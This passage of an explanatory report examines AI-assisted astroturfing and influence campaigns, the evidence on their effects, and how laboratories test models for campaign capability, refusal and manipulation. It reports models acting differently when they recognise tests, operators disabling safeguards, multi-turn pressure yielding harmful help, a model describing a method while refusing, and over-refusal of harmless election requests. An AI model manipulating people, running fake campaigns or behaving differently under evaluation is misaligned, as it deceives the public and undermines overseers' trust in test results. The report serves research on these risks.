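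Unlike most of the campaigns in the takedown reports, this tool gathered people's own complaints. But its questions covered only crime, and it used the answers only to argue for the cameras. A resident who wrote that her street had no working lights would presumably still have received a letter about licence plate cameras.

In Knox County, the sustained movement was on the other side. The commission's vote doesn't prove that the texts had no effect, since the cameras were unpopular and nobody has published how many emails the tool produced. But Smith's case shows that a personal message can lead its recipient to join the opposing side.

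Opponents of the cameras have also had to defend themselves against claims that they are an organised front. Flock's chief executive told one community that the company was "under coordinated attack" from activists who wanted to defund the police, and later apologised. 404 Media describes a newer effort, involving think tanks and Flock's investors, to portray the opposition as Chinese propaganda. Anyone can make such accusations against a real grassroots campaign once officials know that fake ones exist.

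### Twenty thousand comments about water heaters

A larger case concerns the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In June 2025 its board voted 7–5 against rules that would have put a fee on gas water heaters and furnaces to encourage people to buy electric ones. The board had received more than 20,000 comments opposing the rules, Canary Media reports. An agenda item usually gets only a handful.

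The Los Angeles Times later found that the comments came through CiviClick, a company that calls itself an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform" (KFI AM 640, *Bill Handel*, 2026). The Society of Environmental Journalists' *Did Fake Comments Sink SoCal Clean Heat Rules?* reports that a public affairs consultant with industry ties had hired the company. When the agency's staff contacted a small sample of the supposed writers, at least three said they had not written the messages and knew nothing about them.

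Three denials are worrying, but how worrying depends on how many people the staff reached. If they reached 30, the people named would plausibly deny between 2% and 27% of the 20,000 comments, or about 400 to 5,300. If they reached five, most of the comments might be false. Some people who denied commenting may also have filled in a form and forgotten. CleanTechnica (2026) reports advocates' calls for an official investigation and says nobody yet knows who paid for the campaign, whose names it used without consent or whether it broke the law. It also reports that CiviClick faces similar allegations over gas projects in North Carolina.

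Agency insiders think the comments almost certainly influenced the vote, according to the Los Angeles Times report that Government Technology republished. But Floodlight's *California board hits pause on plan to phase out gas appliances*, written at the time, gives other reasons for the board's 7–4 vote to consider milder options. Members worried about the cost to property owners and manufacturers and about the strain on the electricity grid. Two members changing sides would have reversed the result, so a modest influence could have been enough. Members who already had these worries might still have voted no without the comments, which may only have made it easier.

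This is still the strongest case here that an AI-assisted campaign affected a real decision. Each legislator in Kreps and Kriner's experiment received only a few letters, while this office, which usually gets almost no comments, received thousands.

### Real people and invented ones

An official who receives an email can't easily tell whether its named sender exists, holds the view it expresses or has read it. The cases so far include all the important combinations of these three conditions.

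| Message | Does the named person hold the view? | Did that person approve the message? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A resident's own words | Yes | Yes | Smith's email against the cameras |
| An AI draft that a resident chooses to send | Yes | Yes | Emails from supporters who used the Cleveland tool |
| A message in a real person's name without consent | Perhaps not | No | The comments that at least three people in Southern California disowned |
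| A message from an invented person | No such person exists | No | The college student's comments on net neutrality |

Helping a resident write to her council is ordinary campaigning. Unions and charities have handed out template letters for decades, and an AI draft may help someone who finds writing difficult or, like the care worker, has just finished a late shift. Sending a letter that the resident never approved is a different act, even if it matches her opinion. Outsiders can find it hard to tell which has happened. Antell reports one Knox County resident's allegation that the site sent its messages straight to the commission, whereas Smith described an offer to help with a draft.

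Sincere letters from real people can also mislead when a campaign helps only one side. Suppose a company texts 10,000 residents, of whom 3,000 support its product and 7,000 oppose it. Without help, 1% of each group would write to the council. If an AI tool raises this to 10% among supporters, the council gets 300 letters in favour and 70 against. About 81% of the letters then support the product, although 70% of the residents oppose it.

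Calling a sample of the writers would expose invented people and stolen names, but not this kind of distortion, because all 300 supporters would confirm what they had sent. To correct for it, the council would need to survey residents who had not written.

### A propaganda site before and after AI

Researchers can rarely see what AI adds to a campaign, because most campaigns either used it from the start or never did. DC Weekly, a Russian propaganda site that posed as an American news outlet, is an exception. Until September 2023 it mostly copied articles from other sites word for word, and then it began using an OpenAI model to rewrite them. The operators gave this away by publishing some of the model's notes along with the articles.

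For *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) collected 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. After the switch to rewriting stories, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in its busier period beforehand, and it covered a wider range of subjects. The operators had previously depended on a few sites that already had the slant they wanted. Rewriting let them take mainstream stories and add that slant themselves.

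To check the quality, the researchers had 880 Americans read articles about the war in Ukraine, ten from before the switch and ten from after it. Both sets persuaded readers, with no significant difference in persuasiveness, and readers found the site equally credible. But the older articles were copied from other outlets, so the model was matching existing partisan journalism. The participants were also paid to read, so the study is weak evidence of how many people would have visited the site on their own.

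Wack and colleagues also cannot be sure that AI caused the whole increase, since the operators may have changed other things at the same time. Output had dropped in the two months before the switch, so the researchers compared the new output with the busier months before that drop to avoid exaggerating the gain.

The extra articles probably mattered less than the 2.4-fold increase suggests. Wack and colleagues think they served mainly as a backdrop that made the site look like a real newspaper. The site's successes were a dozen or so invented stories, including one that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts, which tens of thousands of people shared and some members of Congress repeated. Publishing more background articles doesn't proportionally increase the number of stories like that.

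### Counting posts that a model wrote

To estimate how common AI-written campaigns are beyond a single site like DC Weekly, researchers have to find them among millions of ordinary posts. In *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams*, Grimme (2026) mixed GPT-written messages into real streams of posts and compared several detectors. The best detector was based on RoBERTa, an older and much smaller language model. Grimme then grouped the results by time, user and topic, because a burst of suspicious posts on one subject is better evidence of a campaign than a single suspicious post.

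The method recovered the campaigns that Grimme had planted. In posts about the 2024 US presidential election, it showed increasing amounts of AI-generated content and coordinated activity.

The result from planted messages deserves more confidence than the one from election posts, because a researcher knows the right answers for planted messages and can count the detector's errors. The right answers for the election posts are unknown, and the error rates may differ from those on planted messages because other models wrote some of the posts and people's writing varies more than a test set does.

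False alarms distort the count of rare AI posts just as they distort the count of rare grievances, and a change in the false-alarm rate can look like a trend. Suppose that 2% of posts are AI-written, and that a detector catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of human posts. It then flags 6.7% of all posts. If people start to write a little more like chatbots, and the detector wrongly flags 7% of human posts, the flagged share rises to 8.7%. A researcher who assumed that the false-alarm rate was still 5% would conclude that the share of AI posts had more than doubled, although it was still 2%.

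Grouping posts reduces the problem if the errors are random, but helps less if they cluster, for instance because hundreds of real supporters paste in the same stiff paragraph from a party's press office. A post written by a model also need not belong to a campaign, since some people ask a chatbot to tidy up their own opinions. The rise Grimme found is plausible, given how many more people were using these tools by late 2024, but it doesn't measure how many fake citizens there were.

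### How much any of this changes

Researchers agree more about AI's role in producing influence campaigns than about the campaigns' effects. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepts that generative AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but treats their influence on public opinion as an open question. The DC Weekly case is consistent with this, since output clearly increased but nobody has measured the effect on the public.

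Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, argue that people have overestimated the influence of generative AI on elections. For a flood of AI misinformation to matter, they say, AI has to help liars more than honest writers, and the misinformation has to reach people and persuade them. They see reaching people as the main bottleneck, because people have limited time, mostly rely on a few trusted sources, and already have more misinformation available than they want. Making more of it does little unless there is unmet demand for it.

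Simon and Altay are also sceptical about persuasion. They cite an analysis of 40 field experiments in which campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections. In another experiment, about 1.7 million voters saw an average of 754 political adverts each over eight months, with minimal effect. They accept that conversations with chatbots can change minds, but point out that study participants were paid to have them.

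This is convincing as an account of national elections. It is consistent with what Eady and colleagues found on Twitter, and with the fact that most operations exposed by AI companies reached tiny audiences. In *Countdown to the Midterms*, Linzer and Harper (2025) also accept that AI caused no widespread catastrophe in the 2024 elections, but they warn against mistaking that for stability.

The argument is weaker for local organising around a latent grievance. Simon and Altay accept that AI content could have more impact where few messages circulate, although they doubt it would do better than other content. A board that normally gets fewer than six comments on an item is such a place. Simon and Altay also say that mass persuasion mostly fails when it goes against what people already want. A campaign for punctual buses would ask passengers to act on something they already want, and would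 not need to change anyone's vote.

Attention is still hard to get, but the recent campaigns partly avoided this problem. The Knox County and Cleveland organisers sent text messages, which arrive even if the sender has no followers. Anyone with a list of phone numbers can do this, so the limit becomes whether people trust a stranger who texts them, and Smith did not.

### Who had the idea

The closest thing to a campaign without human staff appeared in September 2026. In *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns*, Frenkel, Tan and Volz (2026) report in The New York Times that Iran, China and groups in Israel had used hundreds of AI agents built on freely available Chinese models. With very little human involvement, the agents created networks of fake accounts and posted false political content. US officials, who spoke anonymously, said that agents had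 handled every stage, from creating the accounts to coordinating the messages. In most cases, the operators had turned off the safeguards that normally prevent this.

These agents went further than the operators in the takedown reports, who mostly used models for writing and office work. The campaigns were still crude, and the stages the officials listed are steps in carrying out a campaign. Frenkel and colleagues describe posts meant to inflame existing issues, but not agents that discovered a grievance or people who joined anything as a result.

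DC Weekly's operators used a model to help choose subjects. They had it score other outlets' stories for importance, and presumably published the ones that scored well. A story about alleged abuses at the US tax authority got 75, with the explanation that it could affect trust in government. Such scores are judgements about which complaints might resonate, but news outlets had already found and published those complaints.

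So there is no documented case of a model conceiving a movement. People chose the cause in the rallies, the comment campaigns and the fight over the cameras, usually because someone was paying them to promote it.

These records, like the takedown reports, would probably miss a movement designed by a language model. Investigators learned that AI was used in these cases because operators published a model's notes by mistake, an agency released its emails, or a resident found a text message suspicious. An organiser who campaigned openly on a chatbot's suggestion would leave no such evidence.

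## Capability and refusal tests by laboratories and researchers

A laboratory can ask a model to run a campaign and record everything that happens, whereas investigators of real campaigns can study only those that leave traces. Laboratory results are easy to misread because similar tests can measure different things. If a tester asks a model to pack a public meeting with invented residents, recording whether it helps or refuses measures compliance. Measuring capability requires finding out how well the model performs when it doesn't refuse, usually by testing a version with little safety training. Measuring uplift, or how much the model improves what organisers can do, also requires a comparison with organisers who don't have it.

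### A score near zero

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model released only to selected partners, gives an example of how far compliance and capability can differ. Anthropic told the model to run a deceptive influence campaign by itself on simulated social media. The version for partners generally refused from the start, so it completed close to 0% of the task. A "helpful-only" version, with less training to avoid harm, met 59.5% of the success criteria in one scenario and 42.1% in another.

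The model scored near zero because it declined to run a campaign, although it could do a good part of the work. The difference between refusing and being unable matters because users sometimes get around safety training, and people who download an open model can train the refusals out of it. In most of the autonomous campaigns that Frenkel and colleagues reported, the operators had turned the safeguards off.

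A high compliance score is an equally poor measure of capability, because a weak model may agree to run a campaign and then fail to keep each account's persona consistent.

### Campaigns on imitation platforms

In both of Anthropic's scenarios, a hypothetical user supplies only the goal, and the model has to work out how to achieve it and carry out the plan. One goal is to use astroturfing to discourage a candidate's supporters from voting. The other is to find divisions between demographic groups and inflame them with emotional messages suited to each group. The model can use simulated social media tools, while simulated moderators and opponents obstruct it.

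The April version of the test had 70 criteria for each scenario. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports that only two models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, completed more than half the tasks when tested without safeguards. Mythos Preview's scores on the two scenarios average 50.8%, so it barely passes the halfway mark if Anthropic counted them together. Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview still needed substantial human direction for most operational steps and was poor at managing networks of personas. Outside evaluators reached similar conclusions.

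Anthropic later changed the test. Its September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes campaigns lasting several simulated weeks, with account bans and limits on posting. Each model attempted each scenario eight times at each of three difficulty levels. The higher levels had more personas, more platforms and longer campaigns. The table gives the median scores at the hardest level for versions with reduced safety training.

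| Model | Discouraging voters (out of 32) | Inflaming divisions (out of 32) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18.5 | 22.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 29.5 | 28.5 |

The scoring differs too much from April's to compare the results, but the models in the table took the same test. Mythos 5.1 scored 5.5 points higher than Mythos 5 in the first scenario and 5 points higher in the second. The fully trained versions again refused to take part.

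Anthropic compares the scores with two thresholds for harmful manipulation. A model reaches Tier 1 if it can automate more than half of the infrastructure steps in a campaign that would normally need several sophisticated actors. To reach Tier 2, it must be able to run deceptive operations from start to finish with less than 10% human oversight. It must also be able to build relationships, exploit people's trust and change their beliefs over a long period without their noticing.

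Mythos 5.1 scored within the range that Anthropic associates with Tier 2, but the company called the result inconclusive for two reasons. First, the model had nearly reached the test's maximum, with only 2.5 points left to gain on discouraging voters, so the test couldn't measure another improvement as large as the last one. Second, Claude also played the campaign's targets, and only tests with real people can show whether a person comes to trust the model or still holds a new belief weeks later.

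This is a fair reading of the evidence, but it exposes a problem with the test: even a perfect score could not have established that the model had reached Tier 2. A low score could still have been good evidence that the model was below that tier. Anthropic says it is developing a more realistic test and strengthening its safeguards in the meantime.

Outsiders can check only some of this. In April Anthropic published an outline of the scenarios and the overall scores, but not the 70 criteria. Keeping the criteria private makes sense, because a list of everything a successful campaign needs would also help someone run one. But without scores for each criterion, readers can't tell whether a model that met 59.5% of them was failing at planning, at writing or at keeping its accounts active. Other researchers can still build their own tests. The simulated platform in *IO Factory*, for example,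 is meant partly for this kind of adversarial testing and has handled up to 100,000 agents.

### What models refuse

Researchers began testing whether models comply with malicious requests before they tested whether models can run campaigns autonomously. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (2024) introduced DisElect, a set of 2,200 malicious requests and 50 harmless ones about British elections. Most of the 13 models tested broadly complied with the malicious requests. The few that refused also refused harmless requests about elections, so they seem to have been avoiding the subject rather than recognising harm. They were also more likely to refuse to write from a right-wing perspective, which would give right-wing campaigns less help.

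The same researchers ran experiments with 2,340 people to test whether the models' output could pass as human. For almost all models released since 2022, participants failed to recognise the content as AI-written more than half the time. Several models' posts passed as human more often than posts by real people did. The writing was therefore good enough to pass as human two years ago, but the experiments did not test whether it could find an audience or change anyone's mind.

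Later tests suggest that some companies' models now separate harmful election requests from harmless ones much better. Anthropic's test has 300 of each, and the harmless ones include requests for campaign content and civic engagement resources. Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all 600, and Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8%. In September Mythos 5.1 declined 99.67% of the harmful requests and none of the harmless ones. Anthropic also reports that Mythos Preview refused 13.5% of the prompts in a separate test of political even-handedness, but at similar rates across the political spectrum. Anthropic wrote the election test around its own rules, and the prompts differ from DisElect's, so the scores don't measure how much the field has improved.

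Models do worse when a user keeps trying. In conversations that imitated the step-by-step tactics of influence operators, Sonnet 4.6 responded appropriately 90% of the time and Opus 4.7 did so 94% of the time. Anthropic added new multi-turn election tests with Opus 5 in July, and Mythos 5.1 scored 90% on them, plus or minus 5 points. If each conversation independently has a 10% chance of producing an inappropriate response, an operator who starts ten conversations has about a 65% chance of getting at least one.

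How much the operator gains depends on how the model fails. In one of Anthropic's tests, a user asked repeatedly, in different ways, for a list of supporters with invented identities. Mythos 5.1 kept refusing, but while explaining why, it described how someone could put such a list together. A test that counted only refusals would record this as a success. In another test, a user wanted a scene for a novel in which a caller lies about where to vote. The model wrote the scene but left out the caller's words, because they would work just as well in a real call.

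*It's the Thought that Counts* (2025) presents the Attempt to Persuade Eval, in which one model is asked to argue for a position in conversation with another, and a third model judges whether it tried. The test covers 600 topics in six categories, including one for positions that are harmful beyond serious dispute. On the harmful positions, GPT-4o tried to persuade 64% of the time, refused 28% of the time, and did neither 8% of the time. For example, a model can do neither by replying without arguing for anything. Counting every response that wasn't a refusal as an attempt would therefore have overstated GPT-4o's willingness to persuade.

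GPT-4o's attempt rate on these topics ranged from about 56% to 74% when the researchers changed the models that judged the attempts and played the listener. The exact rate is therefore uncertain, but GPT-4o clearly tried more often than not. The test doesn't measure whether anyone would have been convinced. GPT-4o is also an old model now, and its results can't be applied to Claude or to OpenAI's later models, whose safety training is different.

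Another problem with compliance tests is that the newest models often recognise that they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites figures from Anthropic's general audit of its models' behaviour. In 43% of the audit's transcripts for Mythos 5.2, and 35% for Mythos 5.1, signs inside the model indicated that it was treating the situation as a test and letting this affect a substantive choice. As cheema objects, Anthropic doesn't report how this awareness changed what the model did. If awareness makes a model more careful, refusal rates will be higher in tests than in real use, where Anthropic has found operators who got plenty of work out of Claude despite its training.

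### Manipulation tested on people

Unlike Anthropic's campaign test, Google DeepMind's manipulation tests involved real people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. The conversations were about public policy, finance or health.

The researchers count any attempt to change someone's beliefs or behaviour as persuasion. Manipulation is persuasion that bypasses the person's reasoning, for example by misrepresenting the facts or exploiting a bias. By these definitions, a leaflet that quotes the bus contract accurately persuades without manipulating, even if it makes residents furious.

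Participants first rated their belief on a scale from 0 to 100. Some then talked to Gemini for at least five exchanges, while a control group read information on cards. The researchers gave Gemini a hidden goal in every conversation. In one condition they also told it to use specific manipulative techniques, and in the other they told it not to deceive anyone or invent information. Participants then rated their belief again and could commit to an action in principle and to spending money.

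Gemini used manipulative techniques when the researchers told it to, and it changed people's beliefs and behaviour in the experiments. The results differed between subjects and between countries, so a company that tests a model only on Americans may misjudge what the model can do in India.

The control group's cards also favoured one side, so comparing Gemini with the cards tests what a conversation adds to one-sided information. The difference may come more from Gemini's ability to answer questions than from manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy" because honest arguments as well as manipulative ones may have moved people. Comparing the two Gemini conditions better shows what the instruction to manipulate added.

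Akbulut and colleagues found that Gemini wasn't consistently more successful when it used manipulative techniques more often. They had hoped that a strong link between the two would let companies estimate a model's influence by reading its conversations before release, which is much cheaper than recruiting thousands of people. Without that link, a company can't assume that training its model to manipulate less also makes it less influential.

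These studies get closer to real action than most tests, since participants had to make a decision with some consequences. But they made it alone, straight after the conversation, on a subject the researchers had chosen. For ethical reasons, the researchers also had to avoid seriously harming participants.

### Uplift trials, so far for biology

Neither Anthropic's campaign test nor Google DeepMind's studies compare organisers with and without a model. Companies have run such trials mainly on biological weapons. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) lists one trial by Anthropic and none by six other companies, including Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI.

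In Anthropic's trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while another also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed list of the necessary steps.

Anthropic has continued to measure uplift in biology, sometimes by asking people to estimate it. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from an exercise in which teams of experts worked with Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. Such estimates are easier to get than results from a control group but less reliable, because the graders have to imagine how the experts would have managed without the model.

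A trial with organisers would also be harder to grade. Graders can check a bioweapon plan for many of the steps that biologists know it must contain, but nobody has an equally dependable list of what will bring people to a meeting about a local grievance such as bus service.

### How the rules treat manipulation

Akbulut and colleagues note that several developers, including Meta and OpenAI, now mention manipulation or related risks in the documents that accompany their models. The developers disagree about whether to count manipulation among the dangers that could delay a release.

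OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks from its models, tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and models acting autonomously. In 2024 the company rated GPT-4o's persuasiveness as a medium risk, one level above low. In April 2025 it removed persuasion from the framework. The new version covered capabilities that could cause severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm also had to be measurable, new, and either sudden or impossible to remedy. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion in other ways, such as restricting political campaigning and lobbying with its products, and investigating influence operations.

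Tech Policy Press' *How OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* reports that OpenAI decided not to accept political adverts during the 2026 campaign, linking the decision to its concern about "scaled campaign advocacy".

There is a reasonable case for OpenAI's decision. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the large effects in experiments haven't appeared in the outside world. It is also hard to see how a misleading campaign about a bus contract could meet a standard of thousands of deaths. But an investigation begins only after somebody has misused a product, whereas a capability test can give a warning before release.

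In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. A model would reach it if someone could misuse the model to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, with severe harm as a likely result. The company reported that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached this threshold. It based this finding partly on research that Akbulut and colleagues later described in full.

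Companies that sign the safety chapter of the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, agree to assess their most advanced models for four risks: harmful manipulation, weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. The code describes harmful manipulation as strategically distorting the behaviour or beliefs of large populations, or of people who make high-stakes decisions, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. Meta declined to sign the code. OpenAI signed, and so agreed to assess a risk close to the one it had removed from its own framework a few months earlier.

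Anthropic's two tiers come from a framework it wrote to comply with the EU's code and a California law on advanced AI. This may be why the company tests for whole campaigns, since a single persuasive conversation falls far short of influencing a large population.

The EU's AI Act is binding but narrower. It bans subliminal techniques and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Akbulut and colleagues point out that researchers can't ethically cause such harm in an experiment, so they have to look for smaller changes and judge whether these could add up across a population.

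None of these rules treats political organising as harmful in itself. A resident who openly used a model to plan a truthful campaign for punctual buses would be unlikely to break them. The rules also don't treat finding a latent grievance as a separate capability, so companies have had no particular reason to test for it.

### Which steps the tests reach

The table shows which of the five steps each test covers. "Simulated" means the model worked on an imitation platform with other models as its audience.

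| Test | Finding a grievance | Framing | Planning | Carrying out | Getting people to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DisElect | No | Yes | No | Writing content only | No |
| Attempt to Persuade Eval | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Anthropic, 600 election requests | No | Yes | Some requests | Writing content only | No |
| Anthropic, autonomous campaigns | Partly, in one scenario | Simulated | Simulated | Simulated | No |
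| Akbulut and colleagues | No | Yes | No | One conversation | One decision, made alone |

Only Anthropic's scenario about inflaming divisions includes anything like finding a grievance, since the model has to identify divisions before it can exploit them. But the user has already decided what kind of thing to look for, and a model can name the main divisions in most countries from its training data without studying the people there. Anthropic scores the campaign only as a whole, so a model could do well by choosing an obvious division and running its accounts competently.

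A division between groups also differs from a latent grievance. A model that looked for divisions in the bus town might identify one between drivers and passengers, or between young families and pensioners. A campaign built on the second would set the father against the pensioner, even though they are waiting for the same bus.

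## How to test the capability without producing a usable campaign

It is hard to safely test whether a model can find a latent grievance in a particular place and build a movement on it. Suppose a model read a real town's posts, connected the care worker, the father and the pensioner, and drew up a campaign that experts thought would work. The tester would then have a usable plan and a list of people likely to respond to it. Carrying out the plan would show whether the experts were right, but doing so secretly would be an influence operation.

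A leaked plan for an honest bus campaign would do little damage, since handbooks on organising already contain similar plans. A list of named residents and their troubles is more dangerous, because the rival coach firm could use it as easily as a residents' group could. Plans for campaigns that use fake residents are dangerous too, and testing for manipulation may require asking the model for them.

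### A covert experiment on Reddit

The best-known test of AI persuasion on an unsuspecting public took place on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million users. People post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich posed as ordinary users and answered these posts with replies written by language models.

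The draft paper *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) compares three kinds of AI reply, which the researchers assigned to posts at random. For generic replies, the models received only the post. For personalised replies, they also received the writer's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had estimated from the person's earlier posts. The third kind came from a model trained on replies that had previously earned deltas. Generic replies earned deltas 17% of the time, personalised replies 18% and the third kind 9%, compared with 3% for replies by people.

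These percentages cover only 478 of the 1,061 posts, because the researchers excluded posts that later disappeared from the forum. If none of the missing posts had led to a delta, and the three groups were about the same size, the overall rate would fall from about 15% to about 7%, still more than twice the human rate. The comparison with people is less reliable than the comparison between the three kinds of reply, because people choose which posts to answer and how much effort to make. The profiling was the most intrusive part of the study, but the personalised replies did no better than the generic ones within the margin of error, which agrees with most of the experiments on tailoring.

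The forum bans undisclosed AI. Its moderators write in *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025) that they would have refused permission, but the researchers contacted them only after the experiment. The accounts had claimed to be, among others, a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, used a model to label 1,532 of the comments and found that 43% claimed a personal identity, such as a profession, an ethnicity or an experience. The moderators also objected that the researchers had switched from the approved "values based arguments" to personalised ones without consulting the ethics committee again. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* adds that the researchers' instructions to a model falsely stated that the users had consented.

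The researchers replied that people come to this forum to hear arguments against their views, that disclosing the AI would have made the study impossible, and that the study's importance to society justified breaking the rules. They had also read every comment before posting it to check that it was harmless. In their draft, they argue that earlier experiments relied on paid participants who knew they were being observed.

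The researchers were right about that weakness, which also limits most persuasion experiments with chatbots. But reading each comment could not prevent a harm caused by the accounts being fake. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), Sara Gilbert of Cornell University asks whether people will still trust that they aren't talking to bots, and whether the forum can do its job if they don't. The researchers also couldn't be sure they were studying people, since some of the users who awarded deltas could have been bots.

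The university's ethics committee had warned that the study would be "exceptionally challenging", according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. It advised the researchers to justify their approach better, to tell participants as much as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. After the moderators complained, the university formally warned the lead researcher but told the moderators that the risks were minimal and that suppressing the results would be disproportionate. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action. The researchers then apologised and decided not to publish.

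It remained unclear who was responsible. The university told Swissinfo (*How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*) that the lead researcher had left in September 2024 and started the experiment only afterwards. Zurich's data protection commissioner did not know whether to investigate the university or the individuals.

### What safer designs give up

The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had recently tested its models' persuasiveness using a downloaded copy of posts from the same forum. This deceived nobody on the forum, but the people who wrote the posts never saw the models' arguments, so the test couldn't show whether the arguments would have changed their minds.

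Other safe designs involve similar compromises.

| Design | What it can test | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| An invented town with planted grievances | Whether a model finds complaints when the tester knows the answers | Real people's writing and reactions |
| A past movement, with later text withheld | Whether a model spots a grievance that turned out to matter | Certainty that the model doesn't remember the outcome |
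| Separate tests of single steps | Finding, framing or planning, without a complete campaign | How a mistake in one step affects the next |
| Consenting participants on a closed platform | Whether real people agree, sign or return | People who don't know that they are in a study |
| Experts grading plans that nobody releases | Whether a plan looks sound | Whether it would work |

Testers can separate the steps by having a model look for grievances in one invented town and plan a campaign about a given issue in another, so that the grievances and the plan don't fit together. They could still partly study how mistakes in the first step affect the second by giving the planner a slightly wrong grievance, such as that the drivers are lazy, and checking whether it detects that the timetable records contradict this.

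Tests based on past movements use real grievances, but a model may have read about those movements in training. Telling it to ignore what happened later doesn't work, according to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), because models can't reliably judge whether a piece of knowledge comes from before or after a given date. Restricting a search engine by date doesn't solve the problem either. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a date-restricted search that returned an article on how the Electoral College works, which was relevant to the query only because of the events of 6 January 2021.

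If researchers include only towns where a movement arose, a model that always predicts a movement will score well. They would also need to include similar towns where people complained just as much but nobody organised.

Some developers train models only on text from before a fixed date. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) uses such models to check whether ordinary ones have memorized the economic outcomes they are supposed to predict, and finds that the modern ones have. It is unclear from the evidence whether larger models memorize more than a small one. One of the date-limited models in the comparison is small, and if a model like that failed to find a grievance, the much more capable models available to campaigners might still find it.

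A better control is to use events from after a model's training, as *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) recommends for forecasting in general. A tester could ask a model which complaint is most likely to produce a movement in each of 100 real towns, seal the answers and check them against events two years later. This would not interfere with anyone, but the sealed list would be useful to anyone looking for a town to exploit, and the model would be out of date by the time the results came in.

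### Twelve complaints in an invented town

A test can use an invented town, because the model can't have read about it and the person who invented it knows what is wrong there. *Searching for What Matters* (2026) applies this idea to tables of data. It hides 351 relationships in 15 large artificial datasets and asks AI systems to find what affects an outcome, without saying what to look for. The best system had an F1 score of 0.49, compared with 0.35 for its strongest rival. In many failures, the system noticed the right variable but misjudged how or when it mattered. Similarly, if the invented town's grievance came from its bus contract, a model could notice the buses but blame the drivers.

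The following illustration, with invented numbers, applies the same method to grievances. Testers write several thousand posts for a fictional town and hide 12 complaints in them. They also write timetables, council minutes and other documents that reveal the causes. A model reads everything and names 15 complaints, of which 9 are right. Then

precision = 9 / 15 = 60%

recall = 9 / 12 = 75%

F1 = 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75) = 0.67.

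To judge whether 0.67 is impressive, the testers run a simple topic model on the same posts. A topic model is an older kind of program that groups texts by which words tend to appear together. Suppose it produces 20 groups, and reviewers who don't know which method produced each group match 6 of them to planted complaints. Its precision is then 30%, its recall 50% and its F1 score 0.38.

Older methods can identify themes in text more accurately than language models. *Large Language Models Struggle to Describe the Haystack without Human Help* (Li, Calvo-Bartolomé and colleagues, 2025) tested several tools on 2,000 summaries of imaginary science fiction stories, which a model had written based on 16 themes. The tools were scored on how well they recovered those themes, with 1 being a perfect match. A traditional topic model scored 0.56, while two tools based on language models scored 0.18 and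 0.19. One of those two found only four topics. The language models' topics were easier to read, however, and current models may do much better.

In the illustration, one town is too small a test to show that the language model is better than the topic model, so the testers would need several. Finding 9 of 12 complaints is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 47% to 91%. Suppose the language model found the same six complaints as the topic model and three more. If the two methods were equally good, one of them would still find all three extra complaints, and the other none, one time in four.

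They would also need to separate easy grievances from hard ones. Perhaps eight of the 12 are easy because people describe them in the same words, such as "broken lift" or "flooded underpass". The other four are like the late buses, where people complain about different things that have one cause. A model that found all eight easy grievances and one hard one would have 75% recall, even though it sorted complaints well but rarely found the connections between them.

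Some of the six answers marked wrong may match complaints that are in the posts. If the testers used a language model to write the posts, it may have added complaints that nobody planned. If three of the six did match such complaints, precision would rise to 80%, while recall of the planted complaints would stay at 75%. *Searching for What Matters* avoids this problem by checking every proposed relationship against the hidden equations that produced the data, so a system gets credit for valid findings that aren't on the list. A town's posts have no such equations, so people would have to reread the posts to check the six answers.

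To catch lucky guesses, testers could add a twin town with the same kinds of residents and the same number of complaints, but with buses that run on time. A few towns should have no hidden shared cause, because a model may report one simply because the task looks like a test.

### An uplift trial in the same town

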